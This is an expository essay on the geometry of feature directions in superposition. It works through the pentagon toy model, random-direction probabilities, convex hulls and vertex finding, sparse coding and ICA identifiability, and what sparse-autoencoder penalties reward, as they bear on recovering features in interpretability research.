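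The count is the same for every set of lines in general position, as *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026) proves by a different method. The five lines of the pentagon therefore have 10 one-sided choices out of 32, including the version with w_3 and w_4 reversed. The other 22, including the pentagon itself, surround the origin. So five random directions in the plane are one-sided with probability 10/32 = 5/16.

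### More than two features per dimension

Hug and Schneider also interpret p(n, d) as the probability of fewer than d heads in n−1 tosses of a fair coin. If n = 2d, there are 2d−1 tosses, so exactly one of heads and tails comes up fewer than d times, and the probability is one half.

| Features n | Dimensions d | Probability that random directions are one-sided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 | 0.3125 |
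| 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.0005 |
| 1,900 | 1,000 | 0.99 |
| 2,100 | 1,000 | 0.015 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | below 10^−200 |

In high dimensions, the probability that n random directions fail to surround the origin drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as n passes 2d. Hug and Schneider prove that it converges exponentially fast on either side of that threshold. Interpretability researchers usually have in mind many more than two features per dimension, so random directions would be practically certain to surround the origin. Wang and colleagues note that a large Gaussian W therefore almost never gives any activation a unique nonnegative solution when n exceeds 2d by a fixed factor. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) uses the theorem in a proof about matrices that store facts, where it implies that every possible query has a nonnegative inner product with at least one of the random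 vectors when they far outnumber the dimensions.

Even when 40 random directions in ten dimensions happen to be one-sided, Hug and Schneider's formula for the expected number of edges implies that on average only 44% of them lie on extreme rays. For n directions in d dimensions, this share tends to 2d/n when d is high.

### A small shared component changes the answer

All of this depends on the symmetry assumption, and it takes surprisingly little to break it. Suppose that every feature direction contains the same small component:

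w_i = s u + g_i,

where u is a fixed unit vector and g_i is random, with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d, so that its length is about 1. The inner product u·w_i is then s plus noise with standard deviation 1/√d.

With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the noise has standard deviation 0.032, so s = 0.2 is more than six standard deviations. The chance that any of the 10,000 directions has a negative inner product with u is about one in a million. Without the shared component, the directions would almost certainly surround the origin.

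Nearly all of the directions are now extreme rays as well. For feature 1, let v = g_1 − 3u. Its inner product with w_1 is about 0.4, and its inner products with the other directions average −0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. So with probability above 99.9%, v separates w_1 from all the others, and w_1 is not in their cone.

A shared component of this size would be hard to see in any single pair of directions, because it raises the average cosine from 0 to about 0.04, while the random variation between pairs is 0.03. Yet it can determine whether the activation cone has no edges or nearly one per feature.

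### The shapes in trained toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained toy models with 400 independent, equally important features and 30 dimensions, and found that the feature directions tend to settle into a few regular shapes rather than random arrangements. The table gives the inner products between directions in each shape, with every direction scaled to length one.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature | Inner products between different directions |
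| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31, −0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 0.33, 0.14, −0.33, −0.80 |

An antipodal pair is two opposite directions, and a square antiprism is a cube with its top face turned by 45°. The directions in each shape sum to zero, which is a strictly positive relation with every coefficient equal to 1. They also span the subspace that the shape occupies, so they surround the origin within it.

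Larger models combine several shapes in mutually orthogonal subspaces. For example, a triangle and an antipodal pair perpendicular to it store five features in three dimensions. If the subspaces together make up the whole space, the directions surround the origin there too, because they span the space and adding the relations of the separate shapes gives a strictly positive relation among all the directions.

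Feature directions do not surround the origin if even one feature has a dimension to itself. If w_1 is orthogonal to every other direction, all the directions lie in a half-space, as they do for the flat pentagon with a sixth direction pointing straight up. Some of the candidate solutions that Elhage and colleagues consider for three features in two dimensions have this form, with two features in an antipodal pair and the third on its own axis. The importance and sparsity of the features determine which solution has the lowest loss.

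### Why training favours these shapes

When features are very sparse, almost every input has at most one active feature. Suppose only feature j is active, at strength 1, the directions have length one, and the biases are zero. For any other feature i, the output should be zero, but it equals ReLU(w_i·w_j). If the angle between the two directions is obtuse, the inner product is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero, so there is no error. If the angle is acute, the inner product is positive and passes through as an error.

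The pentagon and its one-sided version show how strongly this favours surrounding the origin. Their squared inner products are the same, so without the ReLU, the decoder's interference error summed over the five possible single-feature inputs is 7.5 for both. With the ReLU, the total is 0.95 for the pentagon and 5.81 for the one-sided version.

Ideally, every pair of directions would form an obtuse angle, but at most d+1 vectors in d dimensions can do so. Suppose there were d+2. The first d+1 are linearly dependent, so some combination of them with coefficients not all zero equals the zero vector. If the coefficients had both signs, moving the negative terms to the other side would give a vector z that is a positive combination of each of two disjoint sets of the vectors. Then z·z would be a sum of negative numbers, which is impossible. So the nonzero coefficients all have the same sign,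 and we can take them to be positive. This combination then has a negative inner product with the last vector, which is impossible because the combination is zero.

The argument also shows that d+1 pairwise obtuse vectors surround the origin. They satisfy a nontrivial linear relation with nonnegative coefficients. Every coefficient must be positive, because if one were zero, taking the inner product of the relation with the corresponding vector would give the same contradiction. The vectors must also span the space, because a lower-dimensional subspace cannot contain d+1 pairwise obtuse vectors. Examples include two opposite vectors on a line and the vectors from the center of an equilateral triangle or regular tetrahedron to its vertices.

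If right angles are allowed as well as obtuse ones, the limit rises to 2d directions, which can be arranged as d perpendicular antipodal pairs. The limit in the plane is therefore four, and a fifth direction must form an acute angle with at least one of the others. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions have an inner product of 0.309, and the trained network uses a small negative bias to cut off the resulting error.

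Accepting this drawback can be worthwhile because dropping a feature also increases the network's error. *Feature Geometry in Toy Models*, a set of experiments by an independent researcher, works through a simplified calculation from Anthropic that compares the two effects. For two dimensions, the optimum is five features, even if the input has more. Whether storing a feature is worthwhile also depends on how often it occurs. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rare enough, the network dropped it and stored the other four as two antipodal pairs, which also surround the origin.

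With many more features, the shapes are harder to name. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, note that the trained directions sometimes resemble an equiangular tight frame, a tight frame of unit vectors whose inner products all have the same absolute value. If n = d+1, the frame can be a simplex, the general form of the triangle and tetrahedron, with every inner product equal to −1/d. For larger n, they prove that at most one direction can have inner products mostly of one sign. A frame whose directions sum to zero surrounds the origin, but not every equiangular tight frame has that property, because reversing any of its directions gives another equiangular tight frame.

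### Correlated features and different training runs

The polytopes form when features are independent, but real features tend to occur together. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, correlated features become orthogonal if there is room and otherwise move close together, while features that rarely occur together tend towards opposite directions. The arrangement also depends on the objective. Shi and colleagues point to a toy model with a quadratic loss that favours one large block of features, whereas the ReLU model forms several small polytopes.

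Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used the same kind of autoencoder to study correlations between features. In a small experiment, they gave it twelve features whose correlations run in a cycle. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the network reproduced the circular pattern in the data. With six to ten, it arranged the features in antipodal pairs. With twelve, it gave each feature its own orthogonal direction, so the activation cone had twelve edges, one per feature.

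They then trained autoencoders on Wikipedia text, with one feature for the presence of each of 10,000 common words. At 200 hidden dimensions, related words such as sports terms formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when training penalised large weights. Overlap between related words is useful because, for example, "December" is evidence for "Christmas". Sharing directions also needs smaller weights. A network that uses the ReLU to suppress all interference needs a total squared weight of about n, but projecting correlated features onto a d-dimensional subspace needs only d.

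The twelve months formed a circle in these networks, like the pentagon but with more corners, though this circle may not surround the origin. The plot came from principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the average of the twelve directions first, so the circle would appear centred even if the original directions all leaned to one side. Prieto and colleagues also report that the months' contributions to the output for "Christmas" nearly cancel when all twelve months are present. That would happen if the month directions summed to about zero, but it tests the sum along only one direction.

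The arrangement of features also depends partly on chance. *Feature Geometry in Toy Models* describes runs with six equally important features in two dimensions. Some random initialisations led to a pentagon with one feature left out, and others to a hexagon. In one pentagon run, the researcher replaced the missing feature's initial weights with those from a hexagon run, and the network then learned a hexagon. The result also depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. Plain gradient descent never produced superposition, while Adam, AdamW and RMSProp produced either shape depending on the initialisation. Both shapes surround the origin, so which one forms does not affect vertex finding.

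### Language models

The evidence from language models is indirect. Prieto and colleagues cite earlier findings that related features in language models point in similar directions instead of spreading out as far as possible. Such clusters could surround the origin or all lie to one side of it. Neither Prieto and colleagues nor Elhage and colleagues test whether a language model's feature directions lie in a half-space or measure a component that all the directions share.

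A researcher could use the linear program to test whether a set of directions learned from a language model is one-sided. The result would apply to the learned directions, which may differ from the model's own. A single spurious direction could also change the result, because adding it to a one-sided set can produce a set whose cone contains a line. The researcher could check for this by counting how many directions have a positive inner product with the average direction.

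The mean activation is easier to measure, but it does not show whether feature directions surround the origin. If feature 1 of the pentagon has an average strength of 0.5 and the other four each have an average strength of 0.1, the mean activation is (0.4, 0). This is well away from zero, although the five directions surround the origin.

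## Do limits on feature strength bring the vertices back?

The pentagon's activation cone has no edges, but using a cone assumes that feature strengths have no upper limit. In the toy model each x_i stops at 1, so no activation is longer than 1.618 and the activations fill a bounded region of the plane. Any finite set of activations has a convex hull with vertices. As more data arrive, these vertices converge if strengths are limited, but keep moving outwards if they are not. Whether they converge to points along the feature directions depends on how many features can be active at once.

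We can find the vertices by choosing a vector u and finding the possible activation h with the largest inner product with u. Suppose the data are *k-sparse*, meaning that at most k features are active at once. Since u·h is the sum of the terms x_i (u·w_i), it is largest when up to k features with the largest positive u·w_i are at full strength and the rest are zero. For almost every u, there is a single best activation, which is a vertex, and every vertex arises in this way. Each vertex is therefore a sum of up to k feature directions at full strength. The calculations below assume that the data include these sums or come very close to them.

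### The unit pentagon with one, two or three active features

Suppose first that at most one feature is active. The vertex for u is then the feature direction closest to u in angle. The hull is the pentagon whose vertices are the five feature directions, so vertex finding succeeds even though the cone is the whole plane.

With two active features, the vertex for u is the sum of the two directions closest to u, which are always neighbours. For example, w_1 + w_2 = (1.309, 0.951) has length 1.618 and lies at 36°, halfway between w_1 and w_2. The five sums of neighbours form a larger pentagon, rotated by 36° from the original. Each of its vertices points directly opposite a feature direction; for instance, w_1 + w_2 = −1.618 w_4.

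The true directions are now inside the hull. The side nearest to w_1 runs from w_1 + w_5 to w_1 + w_2 and is 1.309 from the origin, while w_1 has length 1. Vertex finding returns five evenly spaced directions, each the opposite of a real feature. Five features with directions −1.618 w_i that are active one at a time would produce the same hull, so its shape does not reveal the error.

With three active features, if u is within 18° of w_1, it has a positive inner product with w_1, w_2 and w_5, so the vertex is w_1 + w_2 + w_5 = 1.618 w_1. If u is more than 18° from every feature, only two inner products are positive, and the vertex is again the sum of two neighbouring features. The hull is a regular decagon with a vertex every 36°. Allowing a fourth or fifth active feature does not change the hull, because no u has a positive inner product with more than three directions.

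| Active features | Hull | Vertices | Position of w_i |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most 1 | Pentagon of radius 1 | The five w_i | At a vertex |
| At most 2 | Pentagon of radius 1.618 | The five −1.618 w_i | Inside, 0.309 from the middle of a side |
| At most 3, 4 or 5 | Decagon of radius 1.618 | All ten ±1.618 w_i | Inside, 0.618 from a vertex |

The neighbouring vertices w_1 + w_2 and w_1 + w_2 + w_5 differ by w_5, so the side between them has length 1 and is parallel to feature 5. The other sides are parallel to features for the same reason, with two opposite sides of the decagon for each feature.

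Even rare mixtures can determine the hull. A mixture of two neighbours lies outside the original pentagon whenever their strengths sum to more than 1. At the toy model's 5% rate, this happens on about one input in 190. One mixture of features 1 and 2 and one of features 1 and 5, with all the strengths above 0.764, are enough to put w_1 inside the hull. A dataset of 100,000 inputs would contain about 12 of each.

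### A limit on the total strength

Even when features occur one at a time, a weak feature may not have a vertex. Suppose feature 1 never exceeds strength a, while the others reach 1. The segment from w_2 to w_5 is an edge of the hull of the other four directions, and it crosses the half-line through w_1 at distance 0.309 from the origin. So the point a w_1 is a vertex only if a exceeds 0.309. If a is below 0.309, mixtures of features 2 and 5 with strengths summing to less than 1 could produce every activation that feature 1 produces.

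*Successive Nonnegative Projection Algorithm for Robust Nonnegative Blind Source Separation* (Gillis, 2013) gives the general condition. The directions can be recovered from pure samples exactly when each one, scaled to its maximum strength, is a positive distance from the convex hull of the origin and the other scaled directions. For feature 1 of the pentagon, this distance is a − 0.309 when a exceeds the threshold and zero otherwise.

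Gillis assumes only that the strengths in each activation sum to at most 1, so features can occur together. Every activation is then a weighted average of the feature directions and the origin, so no mixture can lie outside their convex hull. Vertex finding therefore needs a limit on the total strength, but the toy model only limits each strength separately, which allows a total of 5.

Limits on the total arise naturally when the strengths are shares of a whole, such as the proportions of different materials in a satellite pixel. *Semi-supervised Vertex Hunting, with Applications in Network and Text Analysis* (Jiang and Ke, 2025) studies cases in which each data point is a mixture of communities or topics with weights that sum to 1. The task is to estimate the corners of a simplex (the general form of the triangle) from noisy points inside it. Jiang and Ke note that the error of the usual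 methods does not shrink as the number of points grows. They propose using a few points with partly known weights, which also removes the need for a data point at every corner.

Probabilities also sum to 1. Earlier researchers had trained small transformers on sequences produced by a process with hidden states, and found that the networks' activations represented the probabilities of the hidden states as a position in a simplex with one corner per state. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for similar simplices in the language model Gemma-2-9B. He grouped related directions from a sparse autoencoder, fitted a simplex to the activations of each group, and selected 13 candidates with three or four corners.

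A good fit to a simplex is weak evidence that the model uses mixtures of its corners, because a group of directions can cover a simplex-shaped region even if the model doesn't. Levinson tested whether position within the simplex predicted the model's next word better than the best single direction in the group. Five of the 13 candidates passed on samples near the corners, in the interior, or both, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. Steering the model towards a corner gave a convincing result for only one of the five, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

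### The pentagon and its reverse

When any number of the pentagon's features can be active together, the hull cannot distinguish W from −W. This follows from the fact that the five directions sum to zero. Given strengths x, all between 0 and 1, replace each x_i with 1 − x_i. These new strengths are also between 0 and 1, and

(−W)(1 − x) = −W1 + Wx = Wx,

where 1 is the vector of ones and W1 = 0. So every activation that W can produce is also one that −W can produce, and the reverse holds by the same argument. The two have the same set of possible activations and hence the same hull. For example, the pentagon with strengths (0.9, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.1) and the reversed pentagon with strengths (0.1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.9) both give h = (0.103, −0.081). If at most three or four features can be active, the hulls are still the same, because both are the decagon.

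The ambiguity can extend to the whole distribution of the data. Suppose the strengths x are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, with every feature always active. Then 1 − x has the same distribution as x, so W and −W give the same distribution of activations, and no amount of activation data can distinguish them.

The decagon rules out every sign choice except W and −W. Each side is parallel to a feature, which gives five lines and 32 ways to choose one direction along each line. Reversing a subset of the directions shifts the hull by minus their sum, so reversing only w_1 would move its centre from the origin to −w_1. For the pentagon, this sum is zero only if the subset is empty, which gives W, or contains all five directions, which gives −W.

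Subtracting the mean activation removes even this information. If the strengths are independent, uniform and always active, each x_i − 1/2 is distributed symmetrically about zero. For any W, reversing one direction then leaves the distribution of the centred activations unchanged, so all 2^n sign choices fit equally well.

Sparse data can distinguish W from −W. A feature that is usually at strength 0 under one account would usually be at strength 1 under the other, so the density of the activations, which the hull does not capture, can be evidence for one account over the other.

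### Far more vertices than features

In the pentagon, every vertex at least points along a feature or its opposite, because the pentagon is symmetric. If every strength can reach 1 and any number of features can be active, the vertex for u is the sum of all the directions w_i with u·w_i > 0, and in general this sum does not point along any single feature.

Each possible pattern of signs of the u·w_i gives a different vertex. For directions in general position, the region count behind Wendel's theorem therefore also counts the vertices. There are 10 for the pentagon and about 586 million for 40 features in ten dimensions. In the second case, a vertex requires on average 20 features to be at full strength while the other 20 are at zero, so a real dataset would contain few vertices, if any.

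The hull's edges still contain the feature directions, since each edge is parallel to a feature and as long as that feature's maximum contribution. (A shape built from segments in this way is a *zonotope*.) But measuring an edge requires data at or near both ends.

### Successive projection stops after two directions

Suppose the data do meet the favourable condition and only one feature is active at a time. Recovery then also depends on the algorithm. The successive projection algorithm, which Barbarino and Gillis (2024), in *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm*, call a workhorse of the field, works as follows:

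1. Select the longest activation. The longest point of a dataset is always a vertex of its hull.
2. Subtract from every activation its component along the selected one.
3. Return to the first step with what remains, and stop after n selections or when nothing remains.

On the pentagon, all five directions start at length 1, so the first choice is a tie. If the algorithm selects w_1, the second step removes the first coordinate of every activation. Features 2 and 5 then have the longest remainders, and the algorithm selects one of them, say w_2.

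| Direction | Initial length | After selecting w_1 | After also selecting w_2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w_1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| w_2 | 1 | 0.951 | 0 |
| w_3 | 1 | 0.588 | 0 |
| w_4 | 1 | 0.588 | 0 |
| w_5 | 1 | 0.951 | 0 |

The first two selections remove both dimensions of the plane, so the algorithm stops with two of the five features. Each selection removes one dimension, so in d dimensions the algorithm finds at most d directions. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, it would miss at least 9,000.

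Barbarino and Gillis describe a version of successive projection that replaces the first projection with a translation, subtracting the first selected point from every activation. This uses up one fewer dimension, so the method finds one more vertex. On the pentagon it could return w_1, w_3 and w_4, for example. Adding a constant coordinate to every activation has the same effect. The cone of the lifted pentagon has five edges but lies in three dimensions, so successive projection still finds only three of them.

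Gillis's nonnegative version avoids this limit. It measures how far each activation is from the hull of the origin and the points selected so far, instead of removing a whole dimension. After w_1, the furthest points are w_3 and w_4, at distance 1. They point away from w_1, so their nearest point on the segment from the origin to w_1 is the origin. If the algorithm selects w_3, the distances of w_4 and w_5 are 0.951, and that of w_2 is 0.691. If it then selects w_4, w_2 and w_5 are both at distance 0.691, and it selects them in turn. It therefore finds all five features.

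This version can still fail when two directions leave the same remainder. Gillis gives the example of (4, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1). After the algorithm selects (4, 0), the other two both leave (0, 1). Every point between them does too, so the algorithm may select a mixture. The pentagon does not have this problem.

Computing the full hull would also return all five features, without the researcher needing to know n. This is easy in the plane but takes a great deal of computation in hundreds of dimensions. Checking whether each activation is a weighted average of the others takes less, because it doesn't require listing the hull's faces. A better algorithm finds the vertices more reliably, but the vertices may not be the features. If two features can be active together, both the full hull and the nonnegative algorithm return the five reversed directions.

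### Polygons made of training examples

Sometimes the vertices correspond to particular training examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the ReLU toy model on limited datasets, whereas the earlier work had generated new inputs throughout training. Their networks had 10,000 features and two hidden dimensions. Each feature was active on 0.1% of inputs, so examples had ten active features on average. They rescaled every example to length one.

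When the dataset was small, the columns of W were scattered irregularly, but the activations of the T training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. The ReLU lets the network store examples the same way it stores features if the examples are nearly orthogonal. These examples were nearly orthogonal because only about 1% of pairs share an active feature. Vertex finding on these activations would return the training examples, each a mixture of about ten features.

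When the dataset was large, the network stored five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. The activations also formed a pentagon, since most examples contained at most one of the five. Henighan and colleagues note a few outliers, which came from the rare examples with two or more. The pentagon is clear in the plot, but outliers that are strong enough become the vertices of a hull.

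The change to storing features began at about 5,000 examples in the original experiments and 20,000 in a replication by Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher. In comments published with the paper, he reports that it happened once the dataset contained each feature roughly ten times. Even in a dataset of 30,000 examples, one that appeared five times took one of the pentagon's corners and displaced a feature. These early 2023 results come from networks with two hidden units and do not show how often memorised examples form corners in larger models. A researcher could guard against such corners by collecting activations from inputs the network has not trained on.

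### Keeping learned directions inside the hull

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called atoms, and reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few of them with nonnegative strengths. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found that training one twice on the same data with different random seeds could give very different atoms. To make the atoms more stable, they required each one to be a weighted average of activations, which confines it to the data's convex hull. This is too slow with hundreds of millions of activations, so they grouped the data into 32,000 clusters and built the atoms from the cluster averages instead. A relaxed version lets each atom move slightly outside the hull.

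They measured stability by finding the best pairing between the atoms from two runs and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. The table gives their results for 2,000 atoms on activations from DINOv2, a vision model.

| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.927 | 89.3% |
| Semi-nonnegative factorization | 0.925 | 67.4% |
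| Convex nonnegative factorization | 0.933 | 55.5% |

TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest feature strengths. The relaxed archetypal version is about as stable as the older factorization methods and reconstructs the data almost as well as the ordinary autoencoder.

A stable answer could still be wrong, so Fel and colleagues also tested the atoms against known objects. They made images that each contained four objects, such as gems or flowers, and checked whether each object's presence could be predicted from the strength of a single atom. On DINOv2, the strict archetypal version was right 95% of the time and the TopK autoencoder 81%. This gain is substantial, because always guessing "absent" would already be right between 56% and 80% of the time, given that each dataset drew on 9 to 20 objects.

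The hull constraint alone cannot explain these results if the origin is in the hull's interior. The hull then contains a small ball around the origin, and any set of atoms can be shrunk to fit inside that ball. Larger strengths make up for the shorter atoms, so the constraint rules out no directions. For example, when the pentagon's features are active one at a time, the hull contains every vector shorter than 0.809, so both the true directions and their opposites fit inside it at length 0.8.

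Fel and colleagues standardised their activations, which normally includes subtracting the mean, so their data meet this condition. Centred activations surround the origin in whatever space they span, and so do their cluster averages.

Fel and colleagues prove a bound on how much the atoms can change when the data change slightly. The bound includes a term proportional to the overall size of the data, so it stays above zero even when the data are identical, and two runs on the same activations may still produce very different atoms.

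The stability must therefore come from something else in the method, possibly the starting point. In the published code, each atom starts at one of the cluster averages, so runs that share those averages begin with the same atoms. Ordinary autoencoders usually start from random ones. The stability score, as defined, also lets an atom match its opposite, so it would give W and −W a perfect score of 1 even though at most one of them can be right.

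*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel and Wang, 2025), a follow-up on DINOv2, explores a model in which activations are sums of several mixtures. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that sum to 1, and the network adds the heads' outputs together. The limit on total strength then applies to each head's output but not to the sum. For a given u, the vertex of the sum is the sum of the heads' vertices for u, just as the decagon's vertices combine several features. Under this model, vertex finding would have to work on each head's output separately, before the network adds them.

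## Can sparsity or statistical independence identify the directions?

The cone and the hull depend on which activations can occur, but not on how often each one does. Frequencies can determine what the shapes don't, such as the choice between W and −W.

### Five rays in the pentagon's data

Suppose that each of the pentagon's features is active independently with probability p, and that the strength of an active feature follows a continuous distribution. Every activation with exactly one active feature then falls on one of five rays from the origin. Exactly one of n features is active with probability np(1−p)^(n−1), and at least one is active with probability 1−(1−p)^n, so the share of pure samples among the nonzero activations is

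np(1−p)^(n−1) / (1−(1−p)^n).

| Probability p that a feature is active | Pure samples among nonzero activations | Share on each of the five rays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 90% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 3.2% |

Mixtures spread over a continuous range of angles, so no single angle contains a positive fraction of them. A histogram of the angles therefore has five spikes on a smooth background, even at p = 0.5. With enough noiseless data, a researcher can find all five directions for any p strictly between 0 and 1, without relying on vertices or an upper limit on the strengths.

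In practice she would discard the zero activations, divide the rest by their lengths, and look for dense clusters on the unit circle. Li, Cichocki and Amari study a two-stage method of this kind in *Analysis of Sparse Representation and Blind Source Separation*. It estimates the directions by clustering, then finds strengths with a small total.

The method benefits from variation in feature strength. If every active feature had strength 1, each mixture would repeat exactly and form its own spike. Features 1 and 2 together would produce a spike at 36°, opposite w_4. At p = 0.05, feature 1 occurs alone 19 times as often as this pair, so the spikes' heights would still distinguish features from mixtures.

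Noise widens the spikes. With a standard deviation of 0.05 in each coordinate, it rotates a pure sample of strength 1 by about 3° and one of strength 0.1 by nearly 30°. It also gives inputs with no active feature short activations that point in random directions. Discarding every activation shorter than 0.5 removes almost all of these and leaves spikes with a standard deviation below 6°, which is narrow compared with the 72° between neighbouring features.

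High-dimensional spaces have room for many well-separated clusters, but pure samples become scarce. With 10,000 features and an average of 20 active per input, the formula gives about 4 pure samples per 100 million activations. A billion activations would contain about 40, so most features would have no pure samples.

### Several active features at once

Mixtures can still reveal the directions if few enough features are active. One example starts with the lifted pentagon in three dimensions, whose directions are (w_i, 1), and reverses features 2 and 4. The new directions surround the origin because they span the space and add to zero with the positive coefficients 0.309, 0.809, 1, 0.809 and 0.309. Their cone is the whole space, so it has no edges.

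Now suppose that exactly two features are active on every input. Each pair of features spans a plane, so the activations lie on ten planes. Every feature direction lies on four of them, one for each partner, while any other line through the origin lies on at most two. A researcher who has found the ten planes can find the features by looking for lines where four planes meet. In each plane, the data fill a wedge between two of these lines, so the researcher can also tell which way each feature points along its line.

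Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki give general conditions for this in *Sparse component analysis and blind source separation of underdetermined mixtures* (2005). W is identifiable up to order and scale if:

1. any d of the directions are linearly independent;
2. at most d − 1 features are active at a time;
3. the data are rich enough to show the hyperplane spanned by every set of d − 1 features.

*Robust overcomplete matrix recovery for sparse sources using a generalized Hough transform* (Theis, Georgiev and Cichocki, 2004), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes an algorithm that counts how many data points could lie on each candidate hyperplane. The algorithm's running time grows only linearly with the number of samples.

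In the plane, d − 1 is 1, so two active features exceed the limit. Each pair of features fills a two-dimensional wedge, and the wedges of the pentagon's pairs cover the plane several times over, leaving no lower-dimensional piece to find. The theorem has to allow for data in which every input has two active features. At p = 0.05, the pentagon's data break the condition only occasionally, and the directions remain easy to find because most nonzero activations come from a single feature.

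In dictionary learning, a stricter condition gives a stronger conclusion. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, require that no two k-sparse strength vectors produce the same activation. This holds if any 2k directions are linearly independent, which takes at least 2k dimensions when there are at least 2k features. Given enough samples, any method that reproduces the data with n directions and k-sparse strengths must then find the true directions and strengths, up to order and scale.

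The pentagon meets the condition for k = 1, since no two of its directions are parallel, but not for k = 2, since features 2 and 5 together can produce the same activation as feature 1. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the result to noisy data. It also shows that researchers can sometimes recover some or all of the directions even when the independence condition fails or they assume too many directions.

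With 1,000 dimensions, these limits allow 999 and 500 active features respectively. The richness condition is harder to meet. There are about 4 × 10^61 ways to choose 20 features from 10,000, so no dataset can include every combination, and real features do not occur in every combination.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, they cite compressed sensing to argue that sparse coding can recover features from superposition, up to a reordering. But compressed sensing usually assumes W is known, so recovering W as well requires dictionary-learning conditions like those above.

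### Independence without sparsity

If all the features are always active, there are no pure samples or low-dimensional pieces, but the directions may still be identifiable if the strengths are statistically independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) is the study of such mixtures, and it is called overcomplete when there are more sources than observed dimensions.

*Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models* (Eriksson and Koivunen, 2004) gives conditions for identifying W that allow n > d. If the sources are independent, none of them is Gaussian, and no two directions are parallel, the data determine every direction up to scale and sign. *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) points out that this uniqueness comes from independence rather than sparsity.

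When there are at least as many observed variables as sources, independence can identify all the directions if one source is Gaussian, but not if two are. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, characterise exactly when the directions can be identified in the overcomplete case, where there are more sources than observed variables. Gaussian sources are not a problem for features, because a feature's strength is never negative and a Gaussian variable can be.

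Cumulants show where the information comes from. These are statistics built from the moments of a distribution (the first is the mean and the second the variance), and for independent quantities they add. If all the pentagon's strengths have the same distribution, with r-th cumulant κ_r, then the r-th cumulant of the activations along a unit vector u is

κ_r × [(u·w_1)^r + … + (u·w_5)^r].

All cumulants of a Gaussian beyond the second are zero, so if the strengths were Gaussian, the data would depend on the directions only through the sum of squares. That sum is 2.5 for every u, so the data would look the same if the pentagon were rotated by any angle.

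For the pentagon, the third- and fourth-order sums do not depend on the angle of u either. The fifth-order sum is (5/16) cos 5θ, where θ is the angle of u, so it reveals the pentagon's orientation. Many ICA methods use statistics only up to fourth order, so they cannot find these directions, even though by the theorem the data determine them. Fifth-order statistics also need a lot of data to estimate accurately. For sparse data, clustering by angle is much easier.

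The theorem does not cover an antipodal pair because its two directions are parallel. Together the two features contribute (x_1 − x_2)w_1, which ICA treats as one source along one line. If that combined source is not Gaussian and no other feature shares the line, the theorem still identifies the line. The researcher then has to use nonnegativity to tell whether the line contains one feature or two. A single nonnegative feature reaches only one half of its line, so if pure samples fall on both halves, there must be a feature in each direction. This test requires the original activations, since subtracting the mean can put even a single feature on both sides of zero.

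Requiring nonnegative strengths does not always fix a direction's sign. It rules out replacing w_1 with −w_1 and x_1 with −x_1. But if x_1 never exceeds 1, a rival account can use −w_1 with strength 1 − x_1 and add 1.618 to the strengths of features 2 and 5. The −w_1 term then contributes x_1w_1 − w_1 and the additions contribute w_1, so the activation is unchanged and all the strengths are nonnegative. Features 2 and 5 are never absent in this account, so requiring every feature to be exactly zero on some inputs excludes it. The account also fails if x_1 has no upper bound, because any constant minus x_1 is then sometimes negative.

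### What a sparsity penalty rewards

Sparse autoencoders minimise reconstruction error and either penalise the atoms' total strength or limit how many atoms are active. This objective may favour other directions even when the dataset determines the feature directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies the version with unit-length atoms and a penalty on total strength, assuming an ideal encoder that always chooses the best strengths.

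Unit-length atoms need a total strength of at least an activation's length to reproduce it exactly, and they achieve this minimum only if every atom in use points along the activation. On pure samples, which have one active feature each, the true set of directions is therefore the exact n-atom solution with the smallest penalty. For instance, the penalty for the pentagon's w_1 is 1 with the true directions and 1.236 with the reversed pentagon.

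Having more atoms than necessary is not a problem in this case. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 atoms on points arranged in a cross, only four became active, one for each arm.

The outcome changes when the data includes mixtures of features. With the true directions, the penalty for features 1 and 2 at strength 1 is 2, but an extra atom at 36° would reproduce the same activation with a penalty of 1.618. Dorrell shows that if there are enough atoms, the optimum has a separate atom for each ray of data, except for points close enough to the bias to ignore. This is a fault of the objective, since the histogram of angles still has exactly five spikes at p = 0.5. A wide enough dictionary would nevertheless get a lower penalty by giving atoms to the mixtures.

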